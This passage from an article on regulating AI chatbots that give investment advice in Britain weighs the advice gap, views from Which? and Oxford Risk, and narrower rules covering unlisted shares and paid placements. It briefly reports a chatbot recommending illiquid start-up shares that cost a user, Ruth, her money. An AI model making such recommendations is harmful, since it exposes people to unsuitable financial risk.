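That would hurt people who have no alternative. Only about 9% of British consumers receive traditional regulated advice, according to Mills. Regulated firms can now offer *targeted support* (recommendations designed for groups of people in similar positions), but a chatbot can respond to one person's details. The consumer group Which? sees risks in AI assistants but also thinks they could help people overcome inertia and avoid impulsive decisions. The evidence from real accounts that an assistant moved investors towards diversified funds supports this view.

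Regulated firms object that they are at a disadvantage because they can't offer similarly personal help without taking on duties that chatbot providers avoid. Greg Davies of the consultancy Oxford Risk argues in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* that giving everyone "a plausible-sounding chatbot" won't close the advice gap, and that AI improves outcomes only if it is built around a real understanding of the client.

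The disagreement is partly about which answers a rule would cover. The clearest benefits so far come from ordinary guidance on diversification and fees, while Ruth lost money on shares in a single start-up that she couldn't sell. A rule against naming any investment would have prevented her loss, but it would also stop a chatbot from suggesting a cheap index fund, which is often the most useful thing it can do. Limiting the new duties to recommendations of unlisted shares, and of products whose sellers pay the chatbot's provider to mention them, would leave most of the useful guidance unaffected. But this narrower rule wouldn't protect someone who put all her savings into one listed company because a chatbot recommended it.
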